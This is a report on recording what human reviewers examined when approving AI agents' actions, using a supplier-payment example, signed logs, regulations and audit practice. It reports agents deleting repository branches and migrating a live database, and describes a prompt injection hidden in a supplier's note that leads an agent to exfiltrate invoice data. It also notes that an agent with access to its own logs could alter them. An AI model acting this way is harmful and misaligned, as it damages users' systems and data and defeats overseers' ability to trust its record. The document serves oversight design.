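# Recording what human reviewers examined when they approved an AI agent's actions

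## What an approval of an agent's action records, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out. Developers call the ordinary parts tools, which are functions that read a file, search a mailbox, run a command or make a payment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. Because tools act on the world, the effects of an agent's mistakes can last after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the AI company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent attempted migrations, which change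 how a database is organised, on a database in live use.

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve or refuse one action before it runs. As Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe in *Agent-Native Applications*, software between the agent and its tools intercepts the proposed action, pauses execution, and shows a reviewer the action and some context. It waits for the reviewer's answer, records it, and resumes accordingly. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol that defines what a reviewer should see.

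Products differ in how often they prompt users for approval. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, did not let them set any permission policy for that browser. Automatic checks are also replacing some human approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent now sends actions to an automated classifier by default on several subscription plans, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If other companies do the same, the remaining human approvals will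 tend to be for actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What the log holds

An oversight log is the stored record of human decisions about an agent's actions and of the review behind them. Its entries can be very short. Anthropic publishes the list of fields that Cowork, its agent for office work, exports whenever someone decides on a permission. With an invented reviewer and an invented payment tool, the main fields of an entry would look like this:

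```
event.name       tool_decision
event.timestamp  2026-11-18T14:02:37Z
user.email       reviewer@example.com
tool_name        pay_invoice
decision         accept
source           user_temporary
```

The last field records the source of the decision. In Claude Code, which uses the same labels, "user_temporary" normally means that the user clicked "Yes" for this one occasion, and "config" means that a rule or setting determined the outcome without a prompt. But according to Anthropic's documentation, in sessions without the interactive interface, later actions that match an earlier approval are also labeled "user_temporary". An auditor who counted those entries as separate human decisions would count too many.

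Claude Code's decision entry also omits the details of the action unless an administrator switches on an extra setting. By default, it even replaces the name of any tool the customer has connected with a generic label. No field records what the user opened or read. The closest substitute is an optional tracing feature, still in beta, that records how long the agent waited for the permission decision, but the user may have spent that time reading or doing something else.

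An entry like the one above is a bare approval. It records who approved what and when, but not how the person examined the action. Sometimes it doesn't even fully identify what was approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the document or code her approval covered, or which policy was in force. An approval may also come from a script instead of a person. When Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype in 150 runs, a script approved every checkpoint so that the runs could finish unattended. Their audit logs recorded the script as the source, which is the right practice because the entries would otherwise have suggested hundreds of human reviews that never happened.

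Some schemes record more detail, but the added detail is often about the agent. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record of everything a coding agent did, including its prompts, its tool calls and their results. The record identifies human reviewers in an optional list of logins or email addresses. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) goes further by treating a human decision as evidence in its own right, and its proposed record includes the approver's authority, the information presented and any modifications. Recording the information presented is a real addition, but it doesn't show what the reviewer did with that information.

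### One payment and four documents

Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier payments. Last week, someone wrote to say that a long-standing supplier's bank details had changed. The agent now asks for permission to pay an invoice from that supplier into the new account, and a reviewer clicks "approve".

To judge this payment properly the reviewer would need four items, which together make up the evidence set:

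- the invoice, with the amount and the account number
- the contract, with the agreed prices and perhaps a rule about who may change payment details
- the request to change the bank details, with its sender and date
- the payment history, with the account that received every earlier payment

A request to change a supplier's bank details could come from a criminal trying to divert the payment or from an honest supplier that has switched banks. The invoice may be genuine in both cases, so the reviewer can find any problem only by comparing the change request with the other documents.

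*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary. The reason to refuse lies several steps earlier, but the approval prompt shows only the last step.

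### From "available" to "affected the decision"

Someone who sees only the approval may assume that the reviewer considered the change request. That assumption covers six separate steps, and each can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | In the payment case | How anyone could know |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The prompt displayed the change request or linked to it | Software observes this directly, by storing a copy of the screen |
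| Opened | The reviewer clicked on it | Software observes this directly, by logging clicks |
| Looked at | The reviewer's eyes rested on the sender's address | An eye tracker can measure it; otherwise it is an inference from time on screen |
| Understood | The reviewer realised that the supplier had never used this address | Inference, for example from answers to questions |
| Weighed | The reviewer set the odd address against a correct invoice and years of smooth payments | Inference, for example from stated reasons |
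| Affected the decision | With a different change request, the reviewer would have decided differently | Inference from comparing decisions; a single decision cannot show it |

Ordinary software can easily record the first two steps. A display snapshot is a stored copy of what the reviewer's screen showed at the moment of decision. An interaction log is an automatic record of what the reviewer opened, scrolled, clicked and searched, with times. An analyst can use the two together to calculate coverage, the share of the evidence set that the reviewer opened or looked at. A reviewer who opened only the invoice and the payment history has a coverage of two out of four.

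A snapshot covers only what passed through the system that took it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that replaying their stored records cannot recover evidence shown outside them. If the reviewer telephoned the supplier on a known number, which is probably the best check available, an interaction log would not record the call. A reviewer who negotiated the contract last month may also not need to open it. Low coverage is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the review was poor.

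Establishing what the reviewer looked at is harder. An eye tracker measures fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot, but few offices have one. The common substitute is dwell time, which is how long an item was open or on screen before the decision. The reviewer can't have read the item on that screen for longer than its dwell time, but may not have read it at all, since a document can stay open while nobody is at the desk.

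The remaining steps take place in the reviewer's head. A tester can ask questions to test understanding, and a written reason is some evidence that the reviewer weighed the items, although people can come up with reasons after deciding. The last step, whether an item influenced the decision, depends on what the reviewer would have decided without it. If the reviewer read all four items carefully, found them in order and approved, but would have approved on the invoice alone, then the other three items didn't change the decision, even though the review was good. To learn whether change requests influence this reviewer, someone would have to vary the requests over many payments and compare the decisions.

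In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved many harmful actions even when they had everything needed to spot the harm. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description and approved 66 of 120 harmful actions (55%). A second group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a complete log of events in time order. This group scored 77% on comprehension questions but still approved 39 of 120 harmful actions (32.5%). A third group saw the same facts as the second, reorganised around the consequence of the action, and approved 29 of 120. That last improvement may be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The participants were also unpaid recruits from social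 media who had nothing of their own at stake. Still, a display snapshot would have shown the full evidence on screen for each of the second group's 39 mistaken approvals.

### Why an approval rate says little

Single entries reveal little about how carefully a reviewer worked, and an approval rate calculated from many entries does not settle the question either. A reviewer who approves nearly everything could be careless or careful.

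If 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses each action with a probability of 3% also refuses 30 and approves 970 on average. But these refusals fall on good and bad actions alike, so on average this reviewer refuses only 0.9 bad actions (3% of 30) and approves the other 29 or so. There is a 40% chance (0.97 to the power of 30) that this reviewer catches none of the bad actions.

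| Reviewer | Bad actions caught, of 30 | Good actions refused, of 970 | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 970 |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 970 |
| Refuses 3% at random (average) | 0.9 | 29.1 | 970 |
| Refuses only good actions | 0 | 30 | 970 |

In general, let *b* be the share of actions that are bad, *d* the detection rate (the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches) and *f* the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

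approval rate = 1 − *b* × *d* − (1 − *b*) × *f*

The log supplies the left-hand side, but all three quantities on the right are unknown. Of these, *d* matters most for safety. If *b* is 3% and the approval rate is 97%, *d* can be anything from 0 to 100%. So Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code does not by itself show whether those users are careful.

If the number of bad actions is known, the approval rate limits how accurate the reviewer could have been. Suppose a reviewer approved 970 of 1,000 actions and refused 30. If 100 of the actions were bad, the reviewer caught at most 30 of them. If only one was bad, at least 29 of the refusals were mistakes. But knowing the number of bad actions means knowing which ones were bad, and an analyst who knows that can more simply count how many of those the reviewer refused.

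Hossain and colleagues report harmful and harmless actions separately because an interface could cut harmful approvals just by making people refuse everything. Total approvals fell from 176 of 240 with the conventional prompt to 132 of 240 with the consequence-based display. Of those 44 extra refusals, 37 stopped harmful actions and 7 blocked harmless ones. A log of bare approvals would show the drop of 44 but not how it divides between harmful and harmless actions.

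### How developers say they oversee agents

A log of approvals captures the moment before an action runs, and would miss much of the oversight that software developers describe. Developers have used agents longer and more heavily than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, including 12 who used agents daily, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits beforehand, such as listing things the agent must never delete. They planned with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They occasionally watched it work, though most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Above all, they reviewed the result afterwards.

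The developers also described shortcuts in their reviews. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the output or the agent's summary for anything odd, and some simply trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." An interaction log of that review might well show full coverage and long dwell time, but not whether the participant understood the code. The log could look very similar to that of another developer, who worked on code that other teams depended on and reported reading and approving every line in order to know exactly what each one did.

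These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and Dhanorkar and colleagues did not check them against recordings or count missed errors. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews are good evidence that some experienced users take such shortcuts, but they cannot show how common the shortcuts are or how much harm they do. The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

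People propose four ways to improve on a record that shows only the approval. Some would keep the record brief and make it secure, so that nobody can dispute who approved exactly which action. Others would add what the reviewer opened and for how long. A third group would add the reviewer's objections, changes and reasons. A fourth would test reviewers by mixing known bad cases, called seeded errors, in among real ones, and would ask for fewer approvals. The groups disagree about whether reviewers who show more signs of inspection catch more errors, how easily people or agents could fake those signs, and how much monitoring of reviewers is justified.

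## The case for a secure record of who approved what

The simplest improvement on a bare approval is a short, exact entry. It contains who decided, when, the full details of the action, the decision, and some proof that nobody has altered the entry since. Security engineers have long kept similar records. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces a standard control that requires each entry to show what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved.

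Suppose the change of bank details in the supplier case was fraudulent and the company finds out a month after paying. The reviewer remembers approving a payment to the supplier's usual account. The team that built the agent insists that the agent made exactly the payment the reviewer approved. Neither side trusts the log, because an administrator could have edited it. A bare approval can't settle this argument, but a lean log can settle most of it, because the entry contains the account number and anyone can check whether the entry has changed.

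Such a log also needs little storage. If each entry takes one kilobyte and reviewers make 1,000 decisions a day, a year of entries fills about 365 megabytes. The fields are easy to interpret. The account number in the entry either matches the one that received the money or it doesn't, whereas a record that a reviewer had a document open for four minutes can mean several things. Reviewers have little reason to resent the log, since it records a decision their employer asked them to make and almost nothing about how they work.

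The main argument for a lean log, though, is that it establishes who is responsible. The University of South Florida (USF, 2024) tells employees that signing a document signals that they accept its contents, and that they should review the supporting material before signing. It also notes that many fraud controls rely on signers doing this review. A secure log can prove who signed, but those controls work only if the signer also read the document.

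### How software makes a log hard to alter

Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot edit or delete existing ones. A correction goes in as a new entry, and the mistaken one stays visible. US rules on electronic records similarly require that changes not obscure previously recorded information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). But the append-only restriction may apply only to normal use of the log. An administrator with access to the underlying files may still be able to change them, so engineers add mathematical checks.

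The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a thousand pages. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who holds the hash of a contract can therefore check whether a copy matches the original by calculating the copy's hash and comparing the two.

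To protect a whole log, software can chain the entries together by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes the account number in entry 1 of a three-entry log. The entry's hash, *h*₁, changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 2. A forger who controls the whole file can quickly repair the chain by recalculating *h*₁, putting it into entry 2, recalculating *h*₂, and so on to the end. The forger fails only if someone else already holds a copy of the original *h*₃, because the repaired chain ends in a different value.

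A single hash, copied to a place the forger cannot reach, thus protects every entry before it from both editing and deletion. Entries added later are not protected until somebody copies the next hash. The log itself should also be kept out of the forger's reach. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for government systems, requires teams to store logs in a different system or component from the one that produced them.

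A hash can show that an entry is unchanged but not who made it, since anyone can calculate a hash. A digital signature adds the missing link to a person or program. The signer has two matching keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they give to everyone. The process has three steps:

1. The signer's software calculates the hash of the entry.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
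3. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the entry and the key. If the entry has changed by a single character, the check fails.

The signature check shows which key produced the signature, but a company must still establish who used the key, because a colleague at an unlocked laptop can produce the same signature as the laptop's owner.

A signed attestation puts these parts into a standard format. It is a statement that identifies its subject, usually by a hash, and makes claims about it. Because the format is standard, other software can check the statement automatically and stop if it is missing or invalid.

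### Agentic Process Evidence as an example

Agentic Process Evidence, the signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose for coding agents, uses these techniques. It usually covers a commit, a saved set of changes to a program's code. While the agent works, a separate recorder keeps a log of each session. When the developer commits the code, the recorder collects the logs of every session that affected the commit and calculates a SHA-256 hash of each log. It then writes a statement that names the commit, lists the hashes, models and tools, and identifies an accountable owner. It signs the statement and stores it with the logs.

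Before the code moves on to the next stage, a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the right commit, and compares every log with its hash. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the gate blocks the code. The agent must not have access to the log store or signing key, since an agent that controlled them could alter the record of its own actions. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but do not report results from using it.

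In the main example, a developer and an agent add a limit on how often customers can send orders to a service. The work takes three sessions and about 20 minutes. The statement names ada@myorg.com as both the owner and the only reviewer. It has no field for when she reviewed the code or what she read, although an organisation could record this in an optional field for custom data.

The format can include a hash of each guideline the agent received, and it is meant to show, among other things, whether the agent saw the context it needed. For the human reviewer, it is meant to show only whether somebody reviewed the work. An automatic policy can block a commit that names no reviewer, but any login in that field would satisfy the check.

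In the example, a program called "agent-runtime-tool" creates the statement, and Ada doesn't sign it herself. A valid signature would therefore prove that a trusted program recorded Ada as the reviewer, but not that she approved the code. A log meant to hold individuals responsible would need the reviewer's own signature, or at least a reliable record of how the reviewer logged in.

Kainan and Hershman state a more basic limit. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. A session that never reached the recorder will be absent.

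The sample log illustrates the difference between a secure record and an accurate one. After the agent writes a new code file, the log lists the file's hash as the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. About 40 seconds later, however, the agent reports that it has added the limit in that file. The hash is presumably a placeholder, since the examples don't come from a real system, but signing the log would protect the wrong value from later changes without correcting it.

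Signing doesn't prevent deletion either. In this design, the gate would detect a missing statement because it starts from a commit and checks for the evidence. In a log of human decisions, however, someone could remove a refusal without leaving an obvious gap, because a refused payment leaves no payment to check against the log. Chaining the entries or numbering them consecutively makes such removals detectable, which matters to anyone who wants to know how often a reviewer refuses.

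### Recording what the screen showed

To reconstruct a reviewer's decision, an auditor needs the exact details of the action and what the agent said about it. Suppose an agent requests approval for a payment to a supplier's new account, but its summary says "Routine payment to an existing supplier" and doesn't mention the new account. An auditor who sees only the payment details will notice the new account number and may blame the reviewer for missing it. If the record also includes the summary, the auditor will want to know why the agent called the payment routine.

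The log should therefore bind the approval to a display snapshot, including any text that an AI system wrote for the reviewer. The company can't rely on regenerating the summary later. Kainan and Hershman note that a coding agent given the same request can take a different path the next time. Similarly, a new summary of the same payment might well mention the new account.

Specialists in digital signatures call the underlying principle "what you see is what you sign". A person reads words and numbers on a screen, but the signing software works on a file, and the two can differ. The screen might cut off a long account number, or the file might contain a field that changes after signing. The signature is valid in both cases, although the person never agreed to what it covers. To prevent this for an agent's action, the approval software can work in a fixed order:

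1. It freezes the action, including the payee, account and amount.
2. It builds the screen from the frozen values and stores a copy of what it displays.
3. It calculates a hash of the stored copy and puts it in the log entry, next to the details of the action.
4. The reviewer approves by signing the whole entry.
5. Just before paying, the payment tool compares the payment with the signed entry and stops if anything differs.

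The final comparison matters because the details can change before the action runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, documents two ways to add human confirmation to agents built on its Bedrock service. In one, the agent pauses and passes the function's name and values to the customer's own application, which asks the user for a yes or no. In the other, the application receives the function call itself and may modify the values before anything runs. In both, the customer's application builds the approval screen. A log kept only on the agent's side would contain the values the agent sent but not how the application presented them, so the application has to take the snapshot.

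*Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a draft chapter of a security standard, has similar requirements. Approval requests must show the complete details of the action, such as the command, recipient and amount, without truncating or transforming them. The approval must also be secured with a cryptographic link, such as a signature. Making high-risk actions wait for a person is a level 1 requirement, but showing the complete details is level 2, so an organisation that met only level 1 could ask reviewers to approve actions from incomplete descriptions.

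Storing every document again for every approval would be wasteful and would spread sensitive data. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, prefer to store references. In their worked example, an agent examines an email that requests a transfer of €184,000 and probably impersonates a client. The agent recommends holding the payment and sends the case to a person. Its report refers to the email, a security alert and a profile of how the client normally writes, but does not copy them. References keep the record small, but the document behind a reference may change or disappear. If the log also holds the document's hash, an auditor can at least detect a change, and the company can store one protected copy for all the approvals that used it.

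A snapshot also has to distinguish documents shown on the screen from those that were only linked. If the reviewer saw the invoice but only a link to the change request, a list of four "available" documents would overstate what the screen showed. Even a careful snapshot is only as reliable as the device, since malicious software could show the reviewer one account number and send another for signing. Some banks address this by showing the amount and payee on a separate device with its own small screen.

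### The entry for the supplier payment

With invented values and shortened hashes, a lean entry for the supplier payment could look like this:

```
entry_number    48213
time            2026-11-18T14:02:37Z
reviewer        reviewer@example.com
tool            pay_invoice
payee           Example Parts Ltd
account         XX12 3456 7890 4471
amount          18,400.00 EUR
invoice         2093
screen_hash     c39b...12ef
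decision        approve
meaning         I confirm that this account belongs to the supplier.
previous_hash   5d1e...a07c
signature       90fa...e3b8
```

The screen hash identifies the stored snapshot, the previous hash links this entry to entry 48212, and the signature comes from the reviewer's own key. If the supplier later complains that no money arrived, the company can establish who approved the payment, which account it was meant for, and which screen the reviewer saw when approving it.

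The "meaning" field matters because "approve" could mean that the invoice is correct, that the budget covers it, or that the account is genuine. The State of Nebraska's *Signature Requirements* (2018), a now-archived policy, specifies what a signature on an invoice verifies. For ordinary purchases, the office director confirms that the goods or services arrived and that the expense is legitimate. A director could truthfully confirm both and still send the money to a criminal's account, because neither statement covers the bank details. The sentence in the example entry does cover them, so a reviewer who has checked nothing has to make a false statement to approve.

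That doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will check. People sign for checks they have not done, and a sentence that appears above every approval button soon becomes familiar. But a specific statement at least tells reviewers what the company expects of them and leaves less room for argument afterwards.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for logging and for human oversight, and both apply only to "high-risk" systems. Kainan and Hershman quote these rules from the text of July 2026. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority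 and support. These organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays supplier invoices doesn't obviously fall into either group.

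Kainan and Hershman point out that keeping a log and making effective oversight possible are different duties under the Act, and its wording supports them. A company could log every approval perfectly and still give reviewers a screen on which nobody could spot a fraud. A log therefore doesn't prove effective oversight, although Fatouros and colleagues describe the append-only audit log as a defence that Article 14 requires.

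OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a more specific list, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. It contains 191 testable requirements, which organisations can use as a checklist or write into contracts with suppliers. As Kainan and Hershman quote it, requirement 12.4.2 covers security-critical actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative, and the log must include "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". This is almost exactly the lean log, without the protection against tampering or the snapshot. Claude Code's default entry leaves out the details of the action, so it would fall short where the requirement applies.

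The US rules on electronic signatures come from another field, food and drug law. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under that law. *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All three must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. Section 11.70 of the Code's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024) covers linking signatures to their records.

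A one-word statement of what a signature means may not satisfy an auditor. A reader of the trade magazine BioPharm International described documents with as many as ten reviewers. An auditor had objected that the company listed their names and titles but did not define what each was responsible for reviewing. The magazine replied that the regulations give little detail on this.

None of these provisions requires a record of what the reviewer examined. Part 11 comes closest, because a signature can carry the meaning "review", but a company complies by stating that a review took place. Some supplier guidance goes slightly beyond the lean log. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends recording the reviewer's reasons along with their identity and the time, but it does not recommend recording which documents the reviewer opened.

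### What a sign-off proves to an auditor

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for years. Many companies rely on management review controls. For example, a manager might compare each month's results with the budget, investigate any large differences, and sign to confirm the review. In many audits of listed companies, the outside auditor has to judge whether such controls work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US regulator that inspects these auditors. According to its *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024), confirming that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

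Auditors have to find out what the reviewer did, and whether the review was precise enough to catch an error that matters. They often fail to do so. In 2023, PCAOB staff inspected 227 audit firms and examined parts of 793 public company audits. Inadequate testing of controls with a review element was the most common deficiency they found in auditors' work on internal controls. In one example, the auditors had not evaluated the specific steps a reviewer took to judge whether the assumptions behind the value of some securities were reasonable. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists the same deficiency among those staff frequently see.

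These findings concern auditors' work, so they do not show how often managers sign without reviewing. Both documents also present the views of PCAOB staff, not binding rules. But their reasoning applies directly to approvals of an AI agent's actions, however secure the log is.

People who favour lean logs can accept all of this and point to the words "by itself". PCAOB staff describe testing whether a control is well designed through a mix of questioning the people involved, observing the company's operations and inspecting documents. The PCAOB does not conclude that companies should record every click a manager makes. A lean log supports this kind of testing because it gives the auditor a complete list of decisions to sample from and, if it includes snapshots, the material each reviewer had on screen. The auditor could take 50 payments, show the same screens to an experienced second reviewer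 who doesn't know the original decisions, and compare the answers.

Snapshots would also help with another deficiency in the PCAOB's lists, where auditors failed to consider that the reviewer had incomplete information. If the snapshots of the supplier payments never include the change request, the approval screen has a fault that affects every reviewer, and the company can correct it without investigating how individual reviewers read.

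Defenders of lean logs also doubt that more detail would show whether reviews were sound. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that reviewers can have the full evidence on screen and still approve harmful actions. A log showing that they had opened every item might have persuaded an auditor that the reviews were sound. A lean log would not mislead auditors in this way, and it avoids intruding on reviewers' privacy. These defenders would use the log to establish who was responsible and separately test a few decisions to assess the quality of review.

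This is a strong reply if the company carries out the tests. Without them, the lean log is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, and even then it doesn't show whether the reviewer opened a linked document, which the company would want to know. Suppose the screen showed the invoice in full but only a link to the fraudulent change request. If the reviewer opened the request and found it convincing, the company should look at how its staff verify new bank details. If the reviewer never clicked the link, moving the request onto the main screen might be enough.

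## The case for recording what the reviewer opened and for how long

An interaction log would show whether the reviewer of the supplier payment clicked the link to the change request. The approval software keeps the log automatically, so reviewers do no extra work, and nobody has to ask them a month later what they remember reading.

Reviewers' own accounts of what they examined are a weak substitute for a record. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies of how clinicians use patient-record software. It notes that surveys are cheap, but people tend to give the answers they think they should give. Observing people in person produces richer information but is slow and expensive, and people may behave differently when watched. After a fraud, a reviewer who is asked about the change request has an obvious reason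 to say they read it.

Timestamped logs can also reveal decisions that were too fast to be reviews. Nobody can read a four-page contract in two seconds, so an auditor can identify an approval that fast as inadequate without judging the reviewer's competence or honesty.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. An algorithm checked whether Cigna accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

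At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If the doctor had spent eight hours every weekday only on these claims, each would have received less than ten seconds. This estimate doesn't depend on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

Former employees confirmed that, as the times suggest, the claims received little or no review. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

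Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, later reported that two members of Cigna health plans had sued, arguing that the company failed to review claims as California's insurance rules require.

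The times are strong evidence that doctors did not read the files, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one wrong denial, in which Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that an independent doctor later found medically necessary. Appeals would have revealed few such errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. A company can therefore record decision times for years without protecting anyone, if the people who read the records treat speed as good performance.

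### What hospital record systems log

Hospitals have long kept interaction logs, mainly for security. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) traces the requirement to keep them to the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The software automatically records who opened a patient's record, whose record it was, what the person did, and when.

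These logs are very detailed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, collected four months of entries from a unit for newborns in intensive care. The data contained 2.8 million actions on the records of 382 patients, or about 7,400 per patient. Their published sample includes six actions by one worker on one patient's record:

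| Time | Event | Gap before the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14:25 | FLOWSHEETS DATA SAVED | 35 seconds |
| 2:15:00 | CHART REVIEW ENCOUNTERS TAB SELECTED | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 2:18:23 | CHART REVIEW OTHER ORDERS TAB SELECTED | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| 2:19:53 | HISTORY ACTIVITY ACCESSED | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 2:21:32 | FLOWSHEETS DATA COPIED FORWARD | 51 seconds |
| 2:22:23 | CHART REVIEW MEDICATIONS TAB SELECTED | |

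The worker selected the "encounters" tab, which lists the patient's visits and stays, and did nothing else in the record for more than three minutes. They may have been reading the list or looking after the baby, and the log doesn't record which. An analyst therefore has to decide which gaps to count as work.

For this unit, Li and colleagues treated any gap longer than two minutes as a break. Under that rule, the six events represent 4 minutes 35 seconds of work. A one-minute cutoff gives 1 minute 26 seconds, and a five-minute cutoff gives 7 minutes 58 seconds. The choice of cutoff can therefore make the work behind the same six events look hurried or thorough.

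Commercial record systems have similar built-in rules, which Rule and colleagues describe. Epic's system stops counting when five seconds pass without a click or keystroke. Cerner's counts actions less than 45 seconds apart as continuous use, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. If a doctor reads a page for 40 seconds without touching anything, Cerner's system counts that time and Epic's doesn't. A company that wanted to flag payment approvals with less than 30 seconds of reading would first have to decide how its software counts those seconds.

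### What physicians did after opening an alert

Logs can also show what someone did after receiving a warning. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) found this in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of a Massachusetts medical group. An earlier trial there had sent primary care physicians messages about the medication of older patients who had just left hospital. The messages had not reduced readmissions, and the researchers wanted to know how the physicians had responded.

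The setup resembles a permission prompt that links to its evidence. Each message contained a short text and some buttons, so a physician who wanted to know more had to open the patient's record. In 616 cases, the researchers could track what the physician did in the five minutes after opening the message. In 208 (34%), the physician went straight to the patient's record. In the other 408, the message stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds before the physician moved on or stopped using the system.

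The wording of the message seems to have mattered. Physicians opened the record immediately after 55% of messages that recommended a change in medication, 47% of those that recommended a test, and 28% of those that only gave information. If an approval log showed a similar pattern, a company could improve its prompts without singling out any reviewer.

The researchers then looked at a longer period and included messages that a colleague had opened first. After 538 of all 799 messages (67%), the physician took some action in that patient's record by the end of the next day. An analyst who looked only at the first five minutes would have missed many of these later visits. But the logs didn't show why the physician opened the record, and the later visits may have had nothing to do with the message, since a physician has many reasons to open the record of a patient who has just left hospital.

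The logs also did not record anything physicians did outside the system, such as phoning a patient. Fifteen seconds may be enough to read a short message and see that the patient's treatment is already in order, so the 408 cases should not all be counted as failures.

Using the logs took a lot of work because nobody had documented what many of the codes meant. The team created simulated patients, had a physician open different parts of their records, and checked which codes appeared at those times. A company could test its approval log the same way before relying on it.

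The logs also didn't preserve what the physician's inbox looked like on a given day. The researchers had to reconstruct it by gathering a year of messages and removing those the physician had already dealt with. A display snapshot would make this reconstruction unnecessary.

### Comparing logs with direct observation

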